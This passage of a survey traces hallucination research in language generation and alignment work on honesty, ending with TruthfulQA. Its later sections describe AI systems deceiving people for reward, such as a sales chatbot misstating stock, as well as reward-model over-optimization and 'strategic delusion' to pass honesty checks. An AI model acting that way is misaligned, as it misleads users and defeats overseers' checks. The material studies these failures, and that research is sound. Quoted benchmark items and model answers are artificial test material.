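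New annotators found that 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies were faithful. The researchers then trained one T5 model on the original conversations and another on the edited ones. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's responses and 23.2% of the second's, although FaithDial was only a third the size of the original dataset. Among the faithful responses, the second model's were also rated more cooperative and engaging, so FaithDial avoided CTRL's main problem.

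An automatic classifier gave a far more favorable result, with the hallucination rate falling from 46.5% to 4.3%. The researchers had trained this classifier in part to tell edited replies from the wizards' hallucinated ones. The human judgments are more reliable, because the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the style of the edits, which the model had also learned to imitate.

FaithDial also provides a rough test of amplification. T5 trained on the original conversations hallucinated less often than the wizards did by either of the audit's counts, so not every model amplifies hallucination. But after training on edited replies, of which only 5.6% were hallucinated, the model hallucinated in 23.2% of its responses. The annotators and test conversations differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that cleaner data removes only part of the problem.

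By then, a large developer had also made support from sources a goal. In *LaMDA* (2022), Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google described a family of dialogue models that could consult external sources, and made "groundedness" one of their measures:

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{responses whose claims about the world have support in authoritative sources}}{\text{responses that make claims about the world}}$$

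Unlike BEGIN, this measure does not check a response against one given passage. It also leaves out remarks such as "That's a great idea", which make no claim about the world. A chatbot could get a high score by making very few claims, so the researchers separately measured what share of all its responses conveyed supported information.

### "I love this band"

If a chatbot given a passage about a band's albums tells the user, "I love this band," the audit's definition counts the statement as a hallucination because the passage does not support it. The same statement from a human wizard also counts, even if that person does love the band. So does the claim that Ringo Starr created Pokémon, although a user who believed it would be misinformed about the subject of the conversation.

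The sentence is worse coming from a machine because it is probably not true. Invented experiences are the clearest cases, since a chatbot has never been to a toga party. Feelings are less clear, because whether a language model can love anything depends on how one interprets its internal states. In both cases, the objection is about truth, and perhaps honesty, rather than faithfulness to the passage.

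FaithDial's own labels are inconsistent on this point. It defines an utterance $u$ as faithful to a set of source statements $K$ if

$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq K,\ \Gamma \neq \varnothing,\ \text{such that } \Gamma \models u,$$

which means that some part of the source entails the whole utterance. One model replied to a question about medicine, "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic," and went on to describe the job correctly. Dziri and colleagues present the reply as faithful, but the passage was about paramedics and did not mention bots. They also encouraged the editors to express sympathy when someone reported a very unfortunate event, and no encyclopedia passage supports "I'm sorry". In practice, they accepted unsupported statements about the speaker if these were true of a bot or merely polite.

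The definition would fit these decisions better if the source included a few facts about the speaker, such as that it is a computer program. The source would then support the remark about paramedics and contradict the one about the bed sheet. Such facts would also help with the problem in *TRUE*, where metrics penalized a chatbot for saying it had never heard of stamps, if someone could establish whether it had. "I love this band" would remain unsupported unless the developer was willing to state what the program feels. If the passage describes the band's popularity, the chatbot can say instead that many people love it.

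## Data and decoding as causes, 2018 to 2022

The audit of dialogue data found that chatbots could learn to hallucinate from the human replies they imitated. Researchers working on summaries, translations and data reports also looked for causes in the training data, the loss and the decoding method. They tried a remedy for most of the causes they proposed and measured how much it helped.

### References with unsupported facts

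*Source-reference divergence* is a mismatch between the information in a source and in its reference text. In an example from *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), a human-written description calls a restaurant reasonably priced, but this is not in the source data. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) explains that the source and reference often come from different places, and that source data tends to be compact and specific while references are more general.

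The mismatch between source and target text is often large. The WikiBio dataset pairs each of its 728,321 tables with the first sentence of a Wikipedia article. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that 62% of these sentences contain information missing from the table. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 titles from Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, and found that 35% required facts missing from the source text. One title dated a Microsoft release to Thursday, though its source named no day.

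Maximum likelihood training teaches a model to reproduce this noise. Let $p(y \mid D)$ be the probability that a human writer produces the text $y$ for the source $D$, let $P(y \mid D)$ be the model's probability, and let $U$ be the set of texts with unsupported facts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log P(y \mid D)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P), \quad \text{which is smallest when } P = p,$$

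$$\text{and so} \quad \sum_{y \in U} P(y \mid D) = \sum_{y \in U} p(y \mid D).$$

The first line is the expected training loss. The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one and is zero only when the two are identical. The second line follows from the first. If 30% of references contain unsupported facts, a perfectly fitted model that samples from its distribution will produce such facts in about 30% of its outputs.

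Beam search can add details more or less often than writers do because it looks for the most probable text. Suppose 30% of writers add a day to an otherwise identical headline, spread evenly over five weekdays. Each version with a day has a probability of 6%, so beam search picks the version without one, which has a probability of 70%. But if 60% of writers add the same word, beam search adds it every time.

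### Cleaning the data

The simplest remedy is to remove the bad pairs from the training data. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers usually score every pair for hallucination, rank the pairs and drop the worst. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, used an entailment classifier to remove headlines that their articles did not support. A system trained on the remaining pairs wrote clearly more faithful headlines in automatic and manual evaluations, while its ROUGE scores hardly changed. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) also found that systems trained on filtered data produced fewer names that were missing from the source. The gains were largest on XSum and a collection of scientific papers.

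Strict filtering can discard too much training data. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a system on only the cleanest 20% of WikiBio. On PARENT, a metric that compares the output with both the table and the reference, precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, corrected the input data in E2E, a dataset that pairs data about restaurants with human-written descriptions. Up to 40% of the pairs had omissions or additions. A program rewrote each input to match its description. If the writer had left out the restaurant's location, for example, the program deleted the location from the input.

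Training on the corrected pairs cut the rate of wrong, missing or added items from 15.9% to 1.0% for a basic system, and from 4.3% to 0.1% for a version that reranked its candidate outputs. But almost all the errors were omissions. Additions accounted for only 0.06 percentage points of the basic system's original error rate, and this rose to 0.20 after cleaning. The improvement is therefore good evidence that noisy data causes errors, but not that cleaning it reduces hallucination.

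### Control tokens

Filippova's main method kept all of WikiBio and gave the model a label for how noisy each example was. To measure the noise, she trained one model to write the reference from the table and another to write it without the table. A word counted as unsupported if the model with the table predicted a different word and gave the actual word a lower probability than the other model did. For example, "French" would count as unsupported in "a French writer" if the table gave only the profession. After "a", the model with the table would predict "writer", while the model without it would give some probability to any nationality, including "French".

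The share of unsupported words determined which of five tags the example received. During training, the tag was part of the input, and at test time Fillippova always supplied the tag for the cleanest examples. People rated the results for 200 tables:

| System | Fully faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tags based on the two models | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |
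| Tags based on word overlap with the table | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |

The tags based on the two models did not reduce coverage, unlike the control tokens in the dialogue system CTRL, which often made the system copy its source. About a third of the sentences were still not fully faithful. Raters judged some of these "mostly faithful", often because the sentence contained a plausible inference.

### Loss truncation

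The training loss has no upper limit, so a model pays a very high price for giving almost no probability to even one odd reference. Kang and Hashimoto found that Gigaword titles with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that followed from the article. Of the titles with losses above 40, more than 80% required new facts. *Loss truncation* uses this difference to drop suspicious examples during training:

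1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way, because losses are uninformative at the start.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold $q$ that separates the highest fraction $c$ from the rest.
3. Continue training with the loss of every example above the threshold set to zero, and update the threshold every 10,000 examples.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$, the new training loss is

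$$L = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\ell_i \leq q]\,\ell_i.$$

With $c = 0.6$, the setting for Gigaword, the rule would keep only the four lowest-loss examples from a group of ten with typical losses. It therefore removes many good titles along with the bad ones.

Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each title came from the article. Titles from the truncated model scored 3.79 on average, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human titles. The human titles scored lower than the truncated model's because so many of them contained facts that were not in the article. However, Kang and Hashimoto had drawn the truncated model's titles only from the most probable tenth of its samples. This selection cut a measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12, below the 0.18 for beam search. Truncation alone balanced quality and diversity better, raising a quality score from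 0.58 to 0.70 and lowering diversity only from 0.98 to 0.88, but the factuality test did not include it.

Loss truncation also depends on false references having higher losses. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that the method struggled to reduce invented names when false references did not have higher losses. Dropping individual tokens instead of whole examples helped, as did removing training examples with unsupported names.

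### Exposure bias

Even with clean references, teacher forcing causes *exposure bias* because it never trains the model to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered in practice.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on the five kinds of text that Koehn and Knowles had used. People judged 1% to 2% of the medical translations to be hallucinations, but 33% to 35% of the others. For example, "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it," and a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines."

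To see why, the researchers measured the probability that a system gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two sentences were about equally likely. So if a system starts with "Do not", the source text does little to stop it from continuing with the medical warning.

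Their remedy was *minimum risk training*. The system generates four candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ of a source $x$, and training lowers their expected error,

$$R = \sum_{\tilde{y}} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y),$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is the probability of each candidate, rescaled to add up to 1 over the four, and $\Delta$ is 1 minus its BLEU score against the reference $y$. Training then shifts probability from poor candidates to better ones. Since the system wrote the candidates itself, it also learns from its own mistakes.

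Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26% for the better of two baseline systems, and from 35% to 29% for the other. Translation quality on familiar text did not consistently improve. Minimum risk training also replaces the word-by-word loss with a score for the whole sentence, so the drop in hallucinations may not be due to reduced exposure bias alone. Most of the hallucinations remained, so there must be other causes.

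The experiment also helps explain the beam search curse. For the better baseline, the hallucination rate was 27% with greedy decoding, 33% with a beam of 4 and 39% with a beam of 50. A wide beam is more likely to keep a hallucination whose first words are improbable, and its later words can then be probable enough to make up for them. Minimum risk training lowered the rate at every width, but the rate still rose from 24% to 32% as the beam widened.

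### Memorized and corrupted pairs

Raunak and colleagues tested whether translation systems were more fragile on training sentences they had memorized. They trained ten systems on different random subsets of a German–English collection. They measured memorization of each sentence pair by how much better the systems translated it when their training data included it than when it did not. They then added a common word, such as an article, to the start of a sentence and checked whether an adequate translation turned into an unrelated one. This happened for 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences and only one of 100 others. When they measured memorization by exact matches instead, the gap was much smaller, eight to four.

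For hallucinations on unaltered text, they added 21,000 wrong pairs to the 160,000 in the training set, in four different patterns. They then had each system translate the same 21 German sentences:

| Wrong pairs added | Result |
|---|---|
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 unrelated translations | 9 hallucinations, including 8 exact copies of training translations |
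| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 translations that repeated themselves |
| The 21 test sentences, each with one wrong translation, 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced |
| None | No hallucinations |

The system trained with shared translations rendered a sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." All five systems scored between 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU on the standard test set, so the usual check would have missed the problem. The percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 21 sentences, and the first three patterns caused fewer hallucinations in translation from English to German. But the link between the type of bad data and the type of hallucination could help developers trace an error to its source.

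Developers also train systems on translations by other systems, which can spread the errors. An automatic detector found 41 suspicious pairs in the original training set. It found 120 after a system trained without added noise retranslated the set, and 688 after the system trained on shared translations did so. Raunak and colleagues recommended filtering out invalid pairs but did not test how well that worked.

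### Uncertainty

Several of these problems should also make a model less certain of the next word. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $v$. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. For the four words in the textbook example ("all", "the", "your" and "that") it is about 1.21, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

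A model's prediction can have high entropy because several words would be suitable or because the model has not learned which one is right. To separate these cases, Xiao and Wang trained five copies of a model and averaged their predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the *aleatoric* part, which comes from the data, and the remainder is the *epistemic* part, which concerns the model. If three copies each give three words equal probability, the total is 1.10, all of it aleatoric. If each copy instead gives 98% probability to a different word, the total is still 1.10, but about 0.99 of it is epistemic.

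In image captions generated by a Transformer, 3% of the verbs predicted with the lowest uncertainty were wrong for the picture, compared with 44% of those with the highest. For sentences generated from Wikipedia tables, people judged 99% of the lowest-uncertainty group faithful, compared with 41% of the highest-uncertainty group. Epistemic uncertainty was the better predictor of hallucinated objects in captions, but the correlation was still weak, between 0.27 and 0.36.

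Xiao and Wang then changed beam search to subtract a penalty $\lambda u$ from each candidate's log probability, where $u$ is the candidate's uncertainty. With a strong penalty on epistemic uncertainty, the share of hallucinated objects in one system's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects, 6,493 instead of 7,328. By these figures, the captions lost roughly 670 correct objects along with about 170 hallucinated ones. A strong penalty on aleatoric uncertainty was worse, turning 28% of captions into generic statements, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

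On the table task, a mild penalty on uncertainty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but cut the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. With a stronger penalty, faithfulness fell back to 80% and fluency fell further, to 73%. Each setting had only 100 sentences, so the gain in faithfulness could be due to chance. Xiao and Wang also pointed out that a model can hallucinate with high confidence, which the penalty does not prevent.

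### The randomness of sampling

Sampling can introduce an error even when the model's most probable word is correct. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured this in models that continued a prompt without a source. Their main metric was the share of names and similar items in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this share was 52.4% with nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$ and 39.9% with greedy decoding. But 33.1% of the greedy outputs ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% of the sampled ones.

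The researchers suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow an opening such as "Samuel Witwer's father is", but once those words are in place, few endings are true. *Factual-nucleus sampling* therefore reduces the nucleus threshold as the sentence proceeds:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p\lambda^{t-1}\}.$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold falls, and $\omega$ is the lowest value it can reach. The threshold returns to $p$ at the start of each new sentence.

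Suppose $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, and a model has written "So long and thanks for", with each word one token. The next token is the sixth, so the threshold is $0.9 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.53. Ordinary nucleus sampling would choose among "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33) and "your" (0.15). With the lower threshold, "all" and "the" are enough, and their probabilities are rescaled to 0.57 and 0.43. With the same distribution at the eighth token, where the threshold is 0.43, only "all" would remain.

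With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42.1%, close to that of greedy decoding, and a repetition rate of 7.1%. Its text was less varied, with a diversity score of 0.55 against 0.88 for ordinary nucleus sampling. Lowering $p$ for the whole sentence gave a worse trade-off.

Lee and colleagues examined greedy outputs from a model with 530 billion parameters to see which errors were not due to randomness. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, but Nicholas Sparks wrote it. It also made up facts, such as that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. Less random decoding cannot fix such errors if the wrong word is the most probable one.

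More training on Wikipedia alone hardly helped, leaving the smaller model's error rate at 42.7% with factual-nucleus sampling. The rate fell to 27.6% when the researchers put the article's title before each sentence to make clear whom "he" or "she" referred to, and to 23.6% when they also excluded the first half of each sentence from the loss.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on temperature are mixed. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the descriptions became less factually consistent as the temperature rose. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) found no such decline when GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. The rewrites averaged 2.48 detected errors at a temperature of 0 and 1.80 at 1, but the counts varied so much between outputs that the difference means little.

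*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested confident errors by Mistral and Qwen models, sampling ten answers to each question. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the answers repeated the same wrong name. At 0.7, the figure was 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and fewer than 7.1% of the answers were correct. At 1, the wrong name was less common, but the text became incoherent instead of correct. Some repetition is expected, since an answer to which a model gives a high probability will recur. Still, the results show that changing the temperature does little to correct errors of this kind. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, does not treat temperature as a remedy because changing it cannot supply missing knowledge or correct wrong associations.

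Researchers are still developing decoding methods that do more than limit randomness. *Token-Guard* (2026), for example, checks for hallucination while the model generates text, but it works less well at high temperatures.

There is less evidence on data cleaning, because most of the measured gains come from smaller systems trained for a single task. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) applies data filtering to instruction tuning, where developers can still inspect pairs of instructions and responses. Pretraining text has no paired source, so a filter has to judge whether the text is true rather than whether a document supports it. Loss truncation would not reliably remove popular misconceptions, because common falsehoods are easy to predict and have low loss. Alignment researchers studied such errors as imitative falsehoods, and later work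 identified scoring rules that reward guessing as another possible cause.

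## Honesty and truthfulness as goals of alignment research, 2019 to 2021

Alignment researchers began training summarizers to test whether a system could learn a goal that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. Writing a good summary was a convenient example of such a goal. To find out what their systems had learned, the researchers had to check the summaries for unsupported claims, which NLP researchers were already counting.

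### Summarizers trained on human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described experiments at OpenAI with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. Raters saw four summaries of a CNN/DailyMail article or a Reddit post and picked the best. The researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusted GPT-2 to maximize

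$$R(D, y) = r(D, y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid D)}{P_0(y \mid D)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of source $D$, $P$ is the probability under the model in training, and $P_0$ is the probability under the original GPT-2. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the raters have judged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the setting for news articles, a summary that is 100 times more probable than under the original model loses about 0.46 points of reward.

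After training on 60,000 human judgments, the system mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers read 30 of its summaries from each collection and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement. For a system trained on human-written reference summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19. That system paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

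Ziegler and colleagues had two explanations for the copying. First, the raters' instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true, so copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Second, some raters may have checked for copied text, which is quick, instead of checking the facts. The raters' other choices fit the second explanation. They preferred the system's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the system's summaries. On Reddit posts, they made the same choice as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% for agreement among the researchers.

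The paper describes the result as a model that copies but "at least does not lie", although the researchers had measured faithfulness rather than truth.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported a second attempt at OpenAI, which used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and trained them only on Reddit posts. This time the researchers worked closely with the raters, explaining their own judgments on practice examples, answering questions in a shared chat room, and having raters write down what each summary seemed to say before reading the post. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

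The reward model learned from pairs of summaries. If a rater preferred summary $y_a$ to summary $y_b$, the loss was

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(D, y_a) - r(D, y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Accuracy affects this loss only by changing which summary the rater chooses. The raters' instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear.

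In one comparison, four of seven raters chose an inaccurate summary of a Reddit post over an accurate one that missed most of the post. A woman had written that shopping for a wedding dress might make her cry, because her mother had left when she was 14. The inaccurate summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not said. The accurate one said only that she would turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers had picked this case to illustrate the conflict, so it is not evidence of how often raters made such choices.

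To evaluate the finished systems, raters also scored accuracy from 1 to 7. A summary that included anything not in the post could get at most 5, even if the addition was true. Under this rule, a summary that correctly expanded "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" would lose at least two points.

Training on preferences improved the summaries' accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and improved their coverage most of all. After an adjustment for length, raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Copying does not explain this result, since the model's overlap with the post, measured by pairs of adjacent words, was 46%, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained on reference summaries. But when the researchers optimized hard against an early reward model, the summaries got worse,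 and eventually the reward model's highest scores tended to go to the summaries people liked least.

Stiennon and colleagues studied summaries partly to prepare for more capable systems, whose mistakes could be subtler and more dangerous. They considered made-up facts in summaries "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", since a reader only has to check the original article. But people read summaries to avoid reading the article. Even with the article in front of them, the crowd workers in the FactCC experiments had barely agreed on which summaries were consistent with it.

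### Deception without intent

A system trained to please raters could learn to mislead them. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper about systems that act only by producing text, defined deception in a way that covers this case without requiring the system to intend anything. They adapted a definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal signals. A system deceives a person if:

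1. The person registers something, $Y$, from the system. $Y$ can be a statement or the absence of one.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if $Y$ meant that $X$ is true.
3. $X$ is not true.

Suppose a shop trains a chatbot with a reward for every sale. The chatbot tells a customer that only one jacket is left when there are 50 in stock, and the customer buys it at once, which would be sensible if the claim were true. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is deception whether or not the chatbot can believe or intend anything. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded withheld signals, but Kenton and colleagues included them because people expect an AI system to cooperate with its users. The chatbot therefore also deceives the customer if it keeps quiet about a broken zip to make the sale. White lies count too, because the definition doesn't require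 the deceived person to be worse off.

Deception differs from error in that it benefits the system. Kenton and colleagues suggested measuring this benefit by the training objective, as a lower loss or a higher reward. A chatbot that misstates what is in stock has made an error if the customer's response does not affect its loss or reward. They thought the distinction was useful because errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate all of them. Developers choose what benefits the system, however, so they can directly discourage deception.

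By this definition, the same invented sentence in a summary could be an error or a deception, depending on how the system was trained. A system trained to imitate reference summaries gains nothing from what readers believe. But a system trained on human ratings benefits if a rater believes the invented sentence came from the article and rates the summary higher as a result. The definition is harder to apply after training, when ratings no longer change the system. Kenton and colleagues allowed for this by also counting progress towards whatever goal the system's behavior suggests as a benefit.

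They discussed *debate* as one remedy, in which two systems argue before a human judge. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. They were hopeful but not certain that this would hold, because debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, and a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth.

### Honesty as one of three aims

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an Anthropic paper, called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their account of honesty has several parts:

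- The system gives accurate information.
- It is calibrated, so that its claims are correct 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence, and it conveys uncertainty without misleading people.
- It is honest about what it can do and what it knows.
- Ideally, it is also honest about its internal state, as far as it has that information.

Askell and colleagues wanted the system to be honest about its actual abilities. This goal conflicts with the simplest method they tried, which was to begin every exchange with 14 invented conversations between a person and a good assistant. A language model continues in the same style, so it may sound like a modest and honest expert without having the expert's knowledge, or might imply that it can book a flight. Imitating a human speaker doesn't guarantee honesty about what the system can do. Dialogue researchers had met a similar problem when a chatbot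 repeated a crowd worker's remark about making togas from bed sheets.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) described honesty as more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, and suggested that some honesty training might not need human raters. For example, a developer can check a system's calibration by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right on questions with known answers. The system's reports about its internal state are much harder to check, because there are no known answers to compare them with.

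Later researchers disagreed about what honesty should include. In *Position*, a paper on how to interpret the three aims, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated *epistemic honesty* (admitting ignorance and expressing uncertainty) from *interactive honesty* (which includes being objective and not simply agreeing with the user). They described the Anthropic definition as mainly about factual accuracy, close to truthfulness and the absence of hallucination. This description fits the first part of the definition, but the 2021 text already included calibration and openness about limits.

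### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

Including accuracy in honesty blurs the difference between a liar and a speaker who is sincerely mistaken. Evans and colleagues kept the two apart. Writing $\text{states}(S)$ for "the system states $S$", they defined three properties:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \\
\text{Honest:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)) \\
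\text{Undeluded:} \quad & \forall S\ (\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))
\end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes what it states and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone does not make a system truthful. If a system believes a memo that wrongly dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923 and repeats that year, it is honest but not truthful. If it believes the memo but gives the correct year, 1932, its statement is true but dishonest. Evans and colleagues thought a fully truthful system would rarely be dishonest in this way, because it could hardly be right about everything without believing what it said.

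A system that never states or believes anything has all three properties, so developers also need it to be informative. A system that makes many statements cannot be strictly truthful, so in practice Evans and colleagues called a system truthful if it rarely stated falsehoods. They reserved "honest" for systems that never stated anything they did not believe, because they thought complete honesty might be possible.

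They also distinguished this *narrow* truthfulness from a *broad* kind, which would require a system to avoid misleading people with true statements, to be clear and calibrated, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They wanted systems to do all of this, but chose narrow truthfulness as the standard because it is easier to specify and check. A system can meet that standard by staying silent. It can also meet it while misleading people with carefully chosen truths, which Kenton and colleagues would count as deception if the system benefited.

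People usually define a lie as a falsehood that the speaker does not believe and tells on purpose. Since it was unclear whether AI systems had beliefs or intentions, Evans and colleagues defined an AI lie as a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They suggested a test based on what the system would say in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a shop's chatbot would say that one jacket was left whether the stockroom held one or 50, but would stop saying so if the claim no longer helped sales. The claim is then selected for benefit rather than truth.

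**Negligent falsehoods.** Proving that a developer's training had selected a statement in this way would be difficult, so they proposed a standard that does not depend on the reason for a statement. It prohibits statements that are unacceptably likely to be false if an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognized the problem. A claim that is probably true can still break the rule if the system makes it with far too much confidence. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information available to the system, what contemporary AI can understand about the subject, and the standards of evidence for that subject. A system with only the memo might reasonably give 1923 as the year the bridge opened. If it could also consult the museum's page, the same answer would probably be negligent.

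### The argument from strategic delusion

Evans and colleagues argued that making AI systems state only what they believe would not be enough to stop lies, because a system can satisfy the rule by changing its beliefs. Suppose the shop's chatbot earns more by telling customers that a jacket is waterproof, and an inspector penalizes any statement the chatbot does not believe. The chatbot could give up the sale, or it could come to believe that the jacket is waterproof, which would let it earn the reward and pass the inspection. Evans and colleagues called this *strategic delusion*. Training that rewarded both the false statement and the appearance of honesty could produce it by accident, or a developer could cause it on purpose.

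They had other objections to relying on honesty alone. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. A network of systems might also produce a falsehood that no part of it stated dishonestly, just as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson whose colleagues have kept the facts from her. Under a truthfulness standard, the company would be responsible if its systems as a whole could have avoided the falsehood.

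The delusion argument depends heavily on what counts as a belief. Evans and colleagues expected a good account to assign beliefs that predict what a system does wherever it acts competently. If the chatbot calls the jacket waterproof in the shop but recommends a different one when a colleague asks what to wear in the rain, by that account it probably does not believe its sales pitch. A real delusion would also have to affect its other decisions, which would hurt its performance in most jobs. As a partial answer, they suggested that a developer could use the system only where the delusion does little damage to its performance, or that the system could switch beliefs on and off. An inspector would then have to compare its beliefs across situations, and there was no reliable way to read them.

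Truthfulness standards have a similar weakness. Evaluators can only reward what they believe is true, so a system trained on their judgments is rewarded for repeating their mistakes. An honesty test could catch this if the system held the correct belief but stated the mistaken one. The problem would grow as systems learned more than their evaluators knew. Evans and colleagues compared this to asking a hunter-gatherer to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They also feared that a government or company could take over the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship or propaganda. To reduce the danger, they wanted AI systems to be free to propose unconventional theories, and adjudicators not to be bound too tightly by earlier rulings.

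These objections suggest using both standards where possible, rather than replacing truthfulness with honesty, because an honest system can still be wrong and in 2021 nobody could test a system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues themselves thought that certifying some systems as honest could be a useful part of a truthfulness standard.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test of narrow truthfulness. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

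Lin and colleagues distinguished two reasons for a model to give a false answer. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct answer is 152,643. The model had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a better fit to that text should reduce such errors. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write this, so training a model to predict human text encourages the false answer. Lin and colleagues called this second kind of error an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer with a high likelihood under the training distribution. A model that predicts the text better may produce more of them.

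An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore counted as truthful, even if the model could have answered correctly in other circumstances. A model that always said "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the researchers also judged whether answers were informative. They counted claims that are true only within a tradition, such as astrology, as false.

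A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. These are the results for GPT-3 in percentages:

| Parameters and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
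|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, standard | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion, standard | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion, standard | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion, standard | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, careful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

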